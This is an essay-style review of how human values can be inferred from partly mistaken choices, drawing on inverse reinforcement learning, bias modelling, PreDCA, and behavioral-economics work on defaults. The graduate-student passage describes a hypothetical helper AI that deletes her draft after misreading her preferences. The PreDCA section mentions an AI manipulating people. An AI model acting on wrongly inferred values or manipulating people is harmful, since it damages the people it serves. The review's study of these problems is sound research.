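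Some later work supports the general idea. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), we can generally interpret a system as an agent in many ways. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system has a goal. A mouse that runs toward some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. But many of their examples are aimed at particular formal definitions, and a better definition might avoid them.

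A reader called Veedrac objected that Armstrong had proved something about mathematical functions, not people. Veedrac argued that temperature scales are arbitrary, and we could choose one that gives hotter things lower numbers, but some things really are hotter than others. In the same way, Veedrac claimed to really prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and said that anyone who denied this would be wrong about the facts. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not describe people as having any specific set of preferences. He thinks it is enough that people can partly define their own preferences through empathy and self-reflection.

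Veedrac's view of agony is more convincing. The claim that a screaming man enjoys his pain and is badly mistaken about how to get more of it seems false, not just an unusual interpretation. But this does not let us identify his values from his behavior. Even if Sam's enjoyment of cake is a fact about his experience, an observer still needs some assumption about how that experience affects what he does. On Veedrac's view, Sam's values are determinate but hidden, while on Armstrong's, the question of what they are is unspecified until we say what would count as an answer.

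Simplicity doesn't help much on either view. If Sam's values are hidden, we can't check whether the simplest explanation tends to be the true one, whereas physicists can when a simple theory predicts something new. If the question is unspecified, it is hard to see why the length of a computer program should determine how we treat him.

People sometimes use simplicity to judge what others want. Suppose a man gives to charity only when someone is watching, and mostly to charities that achieve little. He might care about the poor but be badly informed and, when alone, forgetful, or he might just want to look generous. Most of us would suspect the second, largely because it is simpler. But nobody considers a third explanation that is about as simple, that he hates looking generous and always does what he hates most. We first use our normative assumptions to rule out unfamiliar kinds of explanation,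 and then use simplicity to choose among the rest.

These assumptions also affect what counts as manipulation. Suppose a company shows Sam advertisements until he buys twice as much cake. Either the advertisements gave him a new desire, which he now satisfies rationally, or they overrode his judgment and left his desires the same. Both explanations fit everything he does before and after. An idealization procedure changes people too, so we face the same choice in deciding whether reflection has corrected Sam's mistakes or given him different values.

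Formal methods can also use simplicity once they restrict the planner. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Laurent Orseau and colleagues combined a preference for simple goals with the assumption that an agent usually takes its best action and occasionally acts at random. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues instead assume that a person makes mistakes at first but improves with practice in a specified way. Even then, they can guarantee that an observer will learn the person's rewards only in some cases, and they prove that no such guarantee is possible in others.

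## Which assumptions would make values identifiable again?

Even an observer who knows everything Sam would ever do cannot tell whether he wants the cake without assuming something about the mistakes he makes. In 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed the "easy goal inference problem", which is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He thought the problem was wide open.

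Christiano points out that the usual preference for more accurate models doesn't help here. A perfectly accurate model of Sam would only reproduce his choices, including cake every night. To choose better than Sam, a helper has to know which parts of his behavior are mistakes, so the model of his errors is "the main affair". Christiano doubts that writing one down is any easier than writing down a complete model of human behavior. If we ask for a principled account of what the brain is optimizing, he thinks the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't the values we are looking for.

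He accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies another narrow case, yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a doctor thinks that missing an illness is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. She should then treat anyone whose chance of being ill is above one in five. Her decisions in borderline cases reveal much more about this trade-off than her decisions in obvious cases, which nearly any doctor would decide the same way. The paper proves that uncertain decisions make the trade-off easier to identify, and that an observer can sometimes identify it exactly even if the doctor decides suboptimally. But the observer has to infer only this one trade-off, and already knows that the doctor wants to avoid both mistakes.

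### Biases on a list

One remedy is to list the ways people go wrong, then infer from their behavior both what they want and which of these errors they make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for simulated people choosing where to eat. These people may have false beliefs about which places are open, discount the future hyperbolically (naively or with foresight), or choose somewhat at random.

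In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut shop just before it and eats there. Suppose she is naive and gives a meal $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+t)$. Let the donuts be worth $d$ to her and the cafe meal $c$. At the start, the donut shop is three steps away and the cafe four, so she heads for the cafe only if $c/5>d/4$. At the door of the donut shop, the cafe is still one step away, so she goes in only if $d>c/2$. Under these assumptions, her choices imply that the cafe meal is worth between 1.25 and 2 times as much to her as the donuts, even though she ate the donuts.

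These limits depend on her being naive. Perhaps she wanted donuts all along and did not know that a donut shop nearer her starting point was open. Evans and colleagues give a probability to every combination of preferences, beliefs and biases on the list instead of trying to eliminate such alternatives.

Evans and colleagues tested their method by asking people to interpret the same behavior. In three episodes, someone ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. The method gave a 59 percent probability that this person preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of 50 subjects agreed. This is some evidence that people don't infer preferences simply by counting choices, but a bare majority is not much support for the method. The test also can't show whether the method finds true preferences, because the diner is fictional and the method is judged against other people's guesses. Evans and colleagues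 call for better standards.

Even a correct list of biases may not be enough to identify a person's values. The observer at the gym knew exactly which bias the woman had and still could not tell whether she wanted to be fit. The list might also be missing the bias that matters. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who underestimates the work a paper will take. She allows two weeks, starts a month early, and still misses the deadline after several long nights. An observer whose list contains only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and an AI trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

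When the observer knows which bias a person has, that person's choices can reveal more about their values than a rational person's would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one the optimist values more.

Intervening sometimes lets an observer find out whether someone is biased. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose she is choosing restaurants and fails to notice a fifth of her good meals. At a restaurant where 70 percent of meals are good, she notices a good one 56 percent of the time, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased diner at a restaurant where 56 percent are good. An observer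 who sees only where she eats can only guess which of the two she is.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what she already believes. The surer she is that a restaurant is good, the more bad meals she explains away. The observer can therefore arrange a run of bad meals at her favorite restaurant. An unbiased diner will stop going, while a biased one will keep going back. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if she starts out confident enough, a long enough run distinguishes the two with as little error as the observer likes. The same test fails for the diner who overlooks good meals, since she still notices bad ones. It also only decides between the two explanations the observer started with, so it can't rule out others, such as that she keeps going back because she likes the waiter.

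### Biases learned from examples

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, because someone who consistently pursues the opposite of what she wants also plans in the same way every time. They therefore needed a second assumption, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

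Their simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One person planned optimally. Of the other five, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive, one sophisticated), one looked only a short way ahead, one was too confident that its moves would work, and one was not confident enough. Each of the six also had a noisy version. A neural network used 8,000 demonstrations to learn how a person planned. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 demonstrations included the rewards, and the researchers inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the near-optimal version, the network first learned to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted its planning and the inferred rewards together until they fitted the demonstrations.

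Shah and colleagues then calculated how much true reward an agent would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. The table shows this as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the six people of each kind.

| How the observer models the person | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes she is optimal | 87 | 47 |
| Network that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 |
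| Network that learns how she plans, some rewards known | 87 | 92 |
| Network that learns how she plans, starting near optimal | 87 | 86 |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 3 | 3 |
| Exact calculation that assumes she is nearly optimal | 96 | 48 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that this gain was small compared with the performance lost by using a neural network, since the exact calculation scored 98 percent on the optimal person and the learning methods scored about 87 percent. That conclusion seems too pessimistic, because the exact calculation did far worse than the learning methods when people's choices were noisy. The loss in performance is also an engineering problem that better networks can reduce.

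The network in the fifth row, which did not have the near-optimal start, inferred worthless rewards but predicted behavior best. When the researchers moved the walls of the grids, it predicted 72 percent of the optimal person's moves, compared with 64 percent for the network that had the start. The exact calculation, whose rewards were nearly perfect, predicted only 26 percent. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers all of these figures. Christiano's warning about accuracy thus holds even in a toy world. A researcher who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

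Both assumptions are doubtful for real people. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. If so, a planner learned from someone's shopping will lead to wrong conclusions about what she wants in her marriage. Assuming that a person is nearly optimal rules out the reversed explanation of Sam, but it also favors the view that he likes cake over the view that he is weak-willed. Knowing some of the rewards in advance is more attractive, and we probably do know them for tasks like choosing an energy tariff. But deciding what people want in those tasks is already a normative assumption, and we still need the first assumption to draw conclusions about the disputed tasks.

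### If the assumed model is slightly wrong

Any model of human error will be at least a little wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask whether a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong values. They count two reward functions as close if the functions rank policies in similar ways, so rescaling or potential shaping makes no difference. By this measure, a mistake about $\beta$, the reliability of a Boltzmann-rational person, is harmless. But they prove that, for the standard models, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be close to the true one if the observer is even slightly wrong about the person's policy, her discount rate or the transitions.

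Errors about the policy matter most when choices are close to random. If tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee to someone with $\beta=1$, she takes tea 50.25 percent of the time. An observer who underestimates this by half a percentage point will think she prefers coffee. That mistake may not matter if she hardly cares which she gets, but she would behave the same way if she cared a great deal and chose very unreliably, and then the mistake would be important.

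Ruth, who likes being on the food bank's rota, can illustrate the result about discount rates. Her discount rate is 0.9, but suppose the observer thinks it is 0.89. He looks for rewards that would make someone with a rate of 0.89 behave as she does, and finds these:

| | Ruth's reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Staying off the rota | 0 | −0.9 |
| Joining | 0 | 890 |
| Staying on the rota | 1 | −110 |
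| Quitting | 0 | −1,001.9 |

At a rate of 0.89, the inferred rewards fit perfectly. Joining beats staying off by 0.9, and staying on beats quitting by 1.9, just as they do for Ruth. But if a helper pursues the inferred rewards at Ruth's actual rate of 0.9, joining is worth −19 and staying off −9, while staying on is worth −1,019 and quitting −1,010. The helper will keep Ruth off the rota, or remove her if she is already on it, which is the opposite of what she wants.

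The observer could have avoided such an odd answer by assuming that staying put has zero reward in both states. He would then have inferred 8.2 for joining and −9.2 for quitting. With the correct rate, the same assumption gives Jane's rewards, which are close to these, so his mistake about the rate would have mattered little. The large error is possible because so many reward functions fit, including some with huge rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidates might solve the problem, provided that the true reward function is still among them. Here the assumption excludes the true reward function, because Ruth gets a reward for staying on the rota.

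Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too prove a negative result. Where actions vary continuously, a tiny bias can cause a large error in the inferred reward if it affects exactly the actions in the data. But they consider such a coincidence unlikely, and show that under a further condition

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

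The left side is the expected squared error in the numbers $\theta$ that describe the reward. The right side contains the average difference between how the person behaves, $\pi^*$, and how the observer thinks someone with her rewards would behave, $\tilde\pi$, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. Improving the model of her behavior therefore tightens the limit on the error about her rewards. The constant $c$ comes from the condition, which is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person who already prefers it switch away. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. But in their experiments, which included recordings of real people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

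Skalse and Abate object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. If all the rewards are small, a reward function and its opposite count as close by this measure, even though they reward opposite behavior. More importantly for identification, Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function would fit best if the model were right. Their theorem is therefore useful to an observer who has already removed the ambiguity by other means, which Ruth's observer had not done.

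### Assumptions that people already share

People seem to infer one another's values without a list of biases or a theorem. They mostly agree about when someone is angry, and that alcohol impairs judgment. Armstrong therefore proposes extracting the normative assumptions people already use to interpret one another, rather than working out the right ones from first principles.

Armstrong returns to Alice the poker player, who calls either because she wants money or because she wants to please Bob. If we watched how she responds to Bob's flirting, what she tells her closest friends and what she does after glimpsing his cards, we would soon agree on her motive. The proof still applies, since an agent who wants to please Bob could act exactly like one who wants money in every situation, but we never consider that possibility. For this reason Armstrong calls the problem impossible in theory but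 doable in practice.

He also argues that an assumption can be much simpler than the values it picks out. If we can read an agent's program, for example, the assumption might be a rule that searches it for one component that gives a number to each possible history and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If the rule finds both and confirms that the agent chooses this way, it returns the first component as the agent's reward function. Otherwise, it returns zero. This rule takes only a few lines to write, even if the reward function is millions of lines long.

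As Armstrong says, this rule would return zero for a human brain, which isn't laid out in the way the rule requires. He hopes for a longer rule that works on people and may fail on everything else. His example shows that such a rule need not be as complex as human values, but not how long it would be. Even the short rule has a problem, because a program that chooses actions to minimize a cost would also pass its test, and the cost would be identified as what the agent wants. We could add a line to exclude such programs, but only because we already know that a cost is something to avoid.

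A reader objected that people's assumptions are no easier to identify than their preferences, because we would have to infer them from how people judge one another, and those judgments may also contain mistakes. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier, but he does not think the problem is insoluble, and once we have the assumptions, we can apply them to anyone. He also regards them as part of the definition of human values, so in his view no further fact could make them wrong.

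A second worry is more serious for idealized values. Suppose I think you want one thing, but after long reflection I would conclude that you want another. A system that copies my present assumptions will give the first answer. To reach the second, it has to know where my judgment is limited, which is the original problem applied to me. If most people in a society believe that servants are happy to serve, their shared assumptions will include that belief. The proposal may well identify what people take each other to want now, but identifying what they would want after reflection requires another assumption about which interpretations would survive that reflection.

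### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things that they have never had the chance to act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that human values have a structure that lets us infer many of these preferences, because we value most things for what they lead to. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because scorpions threaten health and nearly everyone values health.

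In his formula, the value of an outcome $o$ to a person is

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_{i}\mathrm{Impact}(o,x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is what $o$ is worth to her in itself, and each impact is the difference she believes $o$ makes to some other outcome $x_i$, weighted by how much she values that outcome. Suppose Miriam counts having the flu as −100 and not having it as 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10 to 4 percent. The impact of being vaccinated is then $-4-(-10)=6$. If she also dislikes needles enough to count the injection itself as −2, being vaccinated is worth 4 to her. An observer who knew her beliefs and her other values could have predicted this without ever seeing her near a clinic.

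The method takes $r(o)$ as an input. If Miriam has faced an outcome, an observer who knew its total value to her could subtract the impacts to find what it is worth to her in itself. He can't do this for an outcome she has never faced, because he has no total to subtract from. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's observation that a man may exercise for his health and want health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason why he hates pain. Instrumental reasoning can lead from a known dislike of pain to the exercise, but it can't establish that the man hates pain without other evidence.

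This matters less for some outcomes than for others. Suppose the value to Miriam of any single outcome in itself lies between −20 and 20. A catastrophe with an impact of −1,000 on other things she cares about must then have a value between −1,020 and −980, so we can be sure that she would want to prevent it. De Font-Reaulx is right to find this reassuring. But preserving a distant, lifeless valley may have no impact on anything else she values, and then we could say only that its value to her lies between −20 and 20. The bound on intrinsic value is also another assumption, and it would not hold for someone who cared enormously about a principle.

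The same structure is useful for modest kinds of idealization. De Font-Reaulx mentions a smoker who wrongly thinks that smoking hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI should respect what the smoker wants or what he would want if he knew the truth. De Font-Reaulx's formula at least lets us calculate what he would want if he knew the truth. Suppose smoking is worth 5 to him in itself. If he believes it has no other effects, its total value to him is 5. If it actually raises his risk of a disease that he values at −200 from 5 to 20 percent, its value with true beliefs is $5-30=-25$. We can replace his beliefs as long as learning the truth doesn't change his intrinsic values. For the food-bank volunteer who would stop wanting company after reflection, $r$ itself changes, and the formula does not describe how.

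### Access to the mechanism

Studying the brain could reveal things that never show up in behavior. Suppose part of Sam wants to paint, but some inhibition always stops the desire from affecting anything he does or says. A brain scan might find the desire even though a complete record of his behavior would not. We would still have to decide whether a desire that he always suppresses is one of his values or something he would be better off without.

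Armstrong suggests looking for the models that people use to think about their situation, and for the judgments of better and worse that they attach to what they imagine. This assumes that these judgments correspond to what the person wants, and it requires some way to tell which judgments are her own. If I imagine how you feel about your job, my brain contains a small model of you that includes your likes and dislikes, which are not mine.

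Neuroscience has not settled where to look for values, either. Researchers often describe the brain as tracking how rewarding outcomes are in themselves and how much reward to expect from each action. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that identifying a person's values with either of these is incomplete. Petersen (2020) writes in *Machines learning values* that one of the field's main philosophical problems is that nobody knows how to determine the content of a system's values from its physical or computational structure.

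Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, has proposed a general answer as part of an alignment scheme called PreDCA. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) describes an AI that treats the people around it as programs running in the physical world. For each program, the AI searches for the *utility function*, a scoring of outcomes, that the program's actions maximize. Every program trivially maximizes a function that rewards doing exactly what that program does, so the AI penalizes complicated functions. If Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket of mixed produce, the AI favors "pick red things" over a list of the four items. It then measures the program's intelligence by how few alternative policies would score higher on the same utility function.

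The normative assumption here is that a person is roughly maximizing something simple, which rules out the reversed explanation of Sam. Soto reports the hope that simplicity will also strip out biases, on the grounds that including a person's shortcomings would make a utility function more complicated. This seems doubtful. Evans and colleagues mention people who smoke every day, wish they could quit and regret each cigarette. "Likes smoking" explains very simply what such a person does, while her wish to live long enough to see her grandchildren grow up does not. Kosoy has said she is optimistic about finding some formula of this kind, but far from confident in the one she first wrote down.

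PreDCA also uses only what people did before the AI existed, so that the AI gains nothing by manipulating them. This precaution is sensible, but it ties the AI to the values people had then. One of Soto's conditions for success is that serving those values leaves room for later moral development.

Someone with a working copy of the mechanism might try to avoid having to separate values from mistakes. He could give the simulated volunteer the memoir and the essay in the order the idealization procedure specifies, let her think, and ask her what she now wants. Christiano's table would also work, since it lists what she would say after any sequence of observations. Either method would establish what she would say, which no amount of data about her present choices can do. But her answer is still behavior, so to treat it as a report of her idealized values, the observer has to assume that after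 the reading she knows what she wants and is telling him the truth.

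## How much can be learned from choices that are partly mistaken?

Nobody has a complete account of how people make mistaken choices, so some economists follow Manski's advice to start with weak assumptions. They assume only that some of a person's choices are sound, and report the full range of preferences consistent with those choices.

### Choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that requires almost no psychology. Option $x$ is better for a person than option $y$ if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. In symbols, $x\,P^*\,y$ if

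$$y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every frame } d \text{ and every menu } X \text{ that contains both } x \text{ and } y,$$

where $C(X,d)$ contains the options she is willing to choose from that menu in that frame. If she sometimes chooses $x$ when she could have had $y$, and sometimes the reverse, the rule does not rank them.

Suppose a diner picks soup over pasta, pasta over salad and salad over soup, but picks soup when all three are on the menu. Her choices between pairs form a cycle. The rule ranks soup above pasta and pasta above salad, because she never picks pasta when soup is available, or salad when pasta is available. It does not rank soup against salad, because she has picked each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle if the observer knows what she would choose from every menu.

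The rule also counts whatever she would pick from a menu, in any frame, as one of the best options on that menu. Bernheim and Rangel show that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs of options than theirs.

To apply the rule, we have to decide what belongs to the frame and what belongs to the option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision for the chooser. A red car is still red if someone else picks it, so its color belongs to the option. The time at which she chooses belongs to the frame, because it describes the act of choosing. Suppose that on Monday she would order fruit for Tuesday's lunch, but on Tuesday she would order cake. Some economists trust Monday's choice because distance protects her from temptation, while others trust Tuesday's because she fully appreciates the cake only then. Bernheim and Rangel think that choices alone cannot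 show which day's choice to trust, so they count both and leave fruit and cake unranked.

They also doubt that she could settle the question herself by choosing which of the two choices should count. She would have to decide by Monday at the latest, when she is as far from the cake as she is in one of the disputed choices.

Because the rule is so cautious, it often gives no answer. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, point out that this happens in a wide range of policy problems. For example, when a company sets a default, it mainly affects the people who would choose differently under another default, and these are the people whose choices conflict.

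To reduce the number of conflicts, Bernheim and Rangel discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding, such as Norma's choice of the yellow box. They use evidence about attention, memory or the brain only to decide which choices to count, not as a substitute for choices.

The rule can also give a wrong answer. Naik and Reck describe a problem that Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues raised in 2012. Suppose that whenever a shop stocks both a famous brand and an obscure one, a customer notices only the famous one. She always buys it, even though she would prefer the obscure one if she saw it. Her choices never conflict, so the rule ranks the famous brand higher.

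### Two defaults and four assumptions

Bernheim and Rangel's rule is most useful when an observer has seen the same person choose in several frames, but researchers usually see each person choose only once. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) work out what can be learned from one choice per person. In their main example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. Under an opt-in policy, the company may use the data only if the customer agrees, and 40 percent of customers share. Under an opt-out policy, it may use the data unless the customer refuses, and 65 percent share. The problem is to infer from these figures how many customers prefer to share.

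Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means here | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | The default does not affect whether a customer prefers sharing | Customers take the default as advice and come to want what it recommends |
| Frame exogeneity | Which default a customer sees is unrelated to how she would choose | The company shows the opt-out form mainly to people who like sharing |
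| Consistency principle | A customer who would choose the same under both defaults prefers what she chooses | She misunderstands what sharing involves, whichever form she sees |
| Frame monotonicity | No customer would share only when sharing is *not* the default | Some customers reject whatever a company has set up for them |

By monotonicity, anyone who shares under opt-in would also share under opt-out, so 40 percent of customers always share. Similarly, the 35 percent who refuse under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in. The remaining 25 percent follow the default. So 75 percent of customers choose consistently, and the proportion of these who prefer sharing is

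$$\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.35}\approx 53\text{ percent}.$$

The observer learns this without knowing which customers are consistent. (If someone shares under opt-out, she may be a keen sharer or may just have left the form as it was.)

The choices of the 25 percent who follow the default give no information about what they prefer. The identified set for the share of all customers who prefer sharing therefore runs from 40 percent, if none of the 25 percent prefer it, to 65 percent, if all of them do.

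Some people will want to stop at the 53 percent. If customers who follow the default have no real preference, as Infante and colleagues suspected of Joe and his cake, there is nothing more to find out about them. Goldin and Reck give the example of a referendum in which the wording of the question affects some votes. Suppose half the voters have a settled view, with 70 percent of them in favor, and the other half follow the wording. If the organizers randomly give each voter one of two wordings that push in opposite directions, the total in favor is $35+25=60$ percent. A proposal that needs two thirds of the vote fails, although 70 percent of voters with a settled view support it.

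### Taking the assumptions away

Suppose we no longer assume that the default pulls everyone the same way. Let $d$ be the proportion of customers who defy the default, sharing under opt-in and refusing under opt-out. To match the observed 40 and 65 percent, the other groups must adjust:

| Always share | Always refuse | Follow the default | Defy the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40-d$ | $0.35-d$ | $0.25+d$ | $d$ |

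Any $d$ from 0 to 0.35 fits the data equally well. Among consistent customers, the proportion who prefer sharing is $(0.40-d)/(0.75-2d)$. This rises from 53 percent when nobody defies the default ($d=0$) to 100 percent when $d=0.35$, but in that case only 5 percent of customers are consistent.

In the whole population, we know only that those who always share prefer sharing and those who always refuse do not. The proportion who prefer sharing is therefore at least $0.40-d$ and at most $0.65+d$. Since we don't know $d$, that proportion could be anywhere from 5 to 100 percent.

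Most customers might prefer an option even if most of them reject it under both defaults. If 30 percent shared under opt-in and 45 percent under opt-out, up to 75 percent might still prefer sharing. The customers who follow the default and those who defy it could all prefer to share, even though each default would lead some of them to refuse.

These bounds are wide because they allow for a very odd population. At the extreme, 35 percent of customers do the opposite of the default, 60 percent follow it and only 5 percent choose the same option under either default. If at most 5 percent defy the default, between 35 and 70 percent prefer sharing. Observers can also partly test monotonicity, which is false if any group of customers shares less under opt-out than under opt-in.

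The consistency principle matters more. If we restore monotonicity and drop the consistency principle instead, we still know that 75 percent of customers would choose the same option under both defaults. But the 40 percent who always share may all misunderstand what the company does with their data, and the 35 percent who always refuse may all have unfounded worries. Any customer could then prefer either option.

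| Assumptions kept | Customers who choose consistently | Consistent customers who prefer sharing | All customers who prefer sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 75% | 53% | 40–65% |
| All but monotonicity | 5–75% | 53–100% | 5–100% |
| All but the consistency principle | 75% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

The bottom row is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behavior alone is compatible with any reward function. A weaker principle would still narrow the range. If at most a tenth of the customers who always share and at most a tenth of those who always refuse are mistaken, then between 36 and 68.5 percent of all customers prefer sharing. If up to half of each group may be mistaken, the range is 20 to 82.5 percent. But we can't determine from the choices alone whether a tenth or a half is the better guess.

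### Who wants a pension?

Goldin and Reck apply their method to a large health care and insurance firm in the United States. Until April 1998, new employees joined the firm's pension plan only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically, at 3 percent of salary, unless they declined. Enrollment was 49.1 percent under the old policy and 85.9 percent under the new one.

Under the four assumptions, 63.2 percent of employees choose consistently, and 77.7 percent of those prefer to enroll. Among all employees, between 49.1 and 85.9 percent prefer to enroll. Without monotonicity, that range widens to between 35 and 100 percent. Monotonicity looks reasonable here because automatic enrollment raised participation in every group of employees that Goldin and Reck examined.

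Narrowing the range further requires an assumption about the employees who follow the default. The simplest is that they have the same preferences as everyone else, in which case 77.7 percent of them also prefer to enroll. Goldin and Reck doubt this, because groups in which more employees choose consistently also tend to favor the plan more. For example, employees earning over \$50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under \$20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling.

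If we infer only that the followers are no more likely than the consistent employees to prefer enrolling, between 49.1 and 77.7 percent of all employees prefer to enroll. Goldin and Reck also try *matching*, which assumes that followers and consistent employees have the same preferences if they have the same pay, age, sex and race. On this assumption, about 71 percent of followers and about 75 percent of all employees prefer to enroll.

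A third approach starts from a theory of why people follow defaults. Suppose an employee goes against the default only if the benefit is worth the bother. Those who follow the default then don't much mind either way, so we would expect them to be more evenly divided than other employees. Goldin and Reck assume that within each group the benefits follow a bell curve and the bother is the same for everyone. They estimate that 56 percent of followers and 69 percent of all employees prefer to enroll.

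All these estimates imply that most employees want the pension. They differ because they rest on different assumptions about the followers, so enrollment records from a million more employees would not reconcile them.

### Learning about people who follow the default

Better data might help. Goldin and Reck suggest changing how easily a frame sways people's choices without changing what they want. For example, a researcher could ask some people to memorize a ten-digit number before they choose, which would probably make them more likely to stick with the default.

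Suppose the internet company introduces a much clearer form, and 45 percent of customers then share under opt-in and 50 percent under opt-out. The proportion who choose consistently has risen from 75 to 95 percent, and the proportion who always share from 40 to 45 percent. Of the 20 percent of customers who became consistent, only a quarter prefer sharing. Since only 5 percent still follow the default, between 45 and 50 percent of all customers prefer sharing.

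This works only if the new form doesn't change anyone's preferences or make anyone *less* consistent. It also tests the assumption that followers resemble other people. That assumption fails in this invented example, where only 25 percent of the customers who became consistent prefer sharing, compared with 53 percent of those who were already consistent.

Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, infer people's preferences from how long they take to decide. People usually choose faster when they care more about the outcome. An indifferent customer should therefore take the same time to accept either default, provided that both push her equally hard. Anyone who accepts a default faster than that probably wanted that option anyway.

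They tested this on an experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would be vaccinated against COVID-19. The share who declined was 34.2 percent when the default was no appointment, 30.3 percent when it was an existing appointment, and 33.5 percent in a third group that saw no default. Benkert and colleagues predicted 33.8 percent for the third group from the first two groups' choices and response times. Averaging the first two groups' rates would give 32.3 percent, and assuming that people who follow the default resemble consistent choosers would give 31.5 percent.

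The prediction was very close, but the test was easy. The two defaults gave answers less than 4 points apart, so any method that stayed between them would be close. With about 200 people in each group, each percentage also has a standard error of around 3 points. The third group is a good benchmark only if people choose correctly without a default. Someone who believes a false rumor about vaccines will decline under all three forms, perhaps very quickly.

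### How much does a mistake cost?

Even if we knew how many people a frame misleads, we would not know how much harm it does them. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, complain that behavioral economists have done far more to show that people make mistakes than to measure what the mistakes cost. If $u$ stands for a person's preferences, $u(i)$ for how good option $i$ is for her and $u^*$ for how good her best option is, the average loss in a population is

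$$\sum_u \Pr(u)\sum_i\,[u^*-u(i)]\,\Pr(i\mid u).$$

Each term multiplies how bad an option is by how often people with those preferences choose it. A framing experiment shows how the frequency of each choice changes, but not how bad the options are.

One example is an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Subjects imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. Many more people chose the gamble when the programs were described by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved. But both programs save 200 people on average, so they are equally good to someone who cares only about the average. If all the subjects were like that, the wording greatly changed their choices without leading any of them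 to a worse one.

The size of the loss can also change which frame is better. Suppose that 25 of every 100 customers follow the privacy default, and that 15 of them prefer sharing and 10 prefer privacy. Then 10 customers end up with the wrong setting under opt-out, and 15 do under opt-in. But if losing privacy is a loss of 3 units to those who value it, and missing out on personalized advertising is a loss of 1 unit to those who like it, the average loss per customer is $0.10\times3=0.30$ under opt-out and $0.15\times1=0.15$ under opt-in. Goldin and Reck show how to estimate such amounts from how people's choices respond to prices, but this requires further assumptions about how preferences relate to consistency.

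*Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) finds such a reversal in practice. It compares two ways of getting more people to use WIC, a US food program for low-income mothers and young children. One raised participation more, largely by getting people's attention. The other did much more good per dollar because the people it brought in valued the benefits more.

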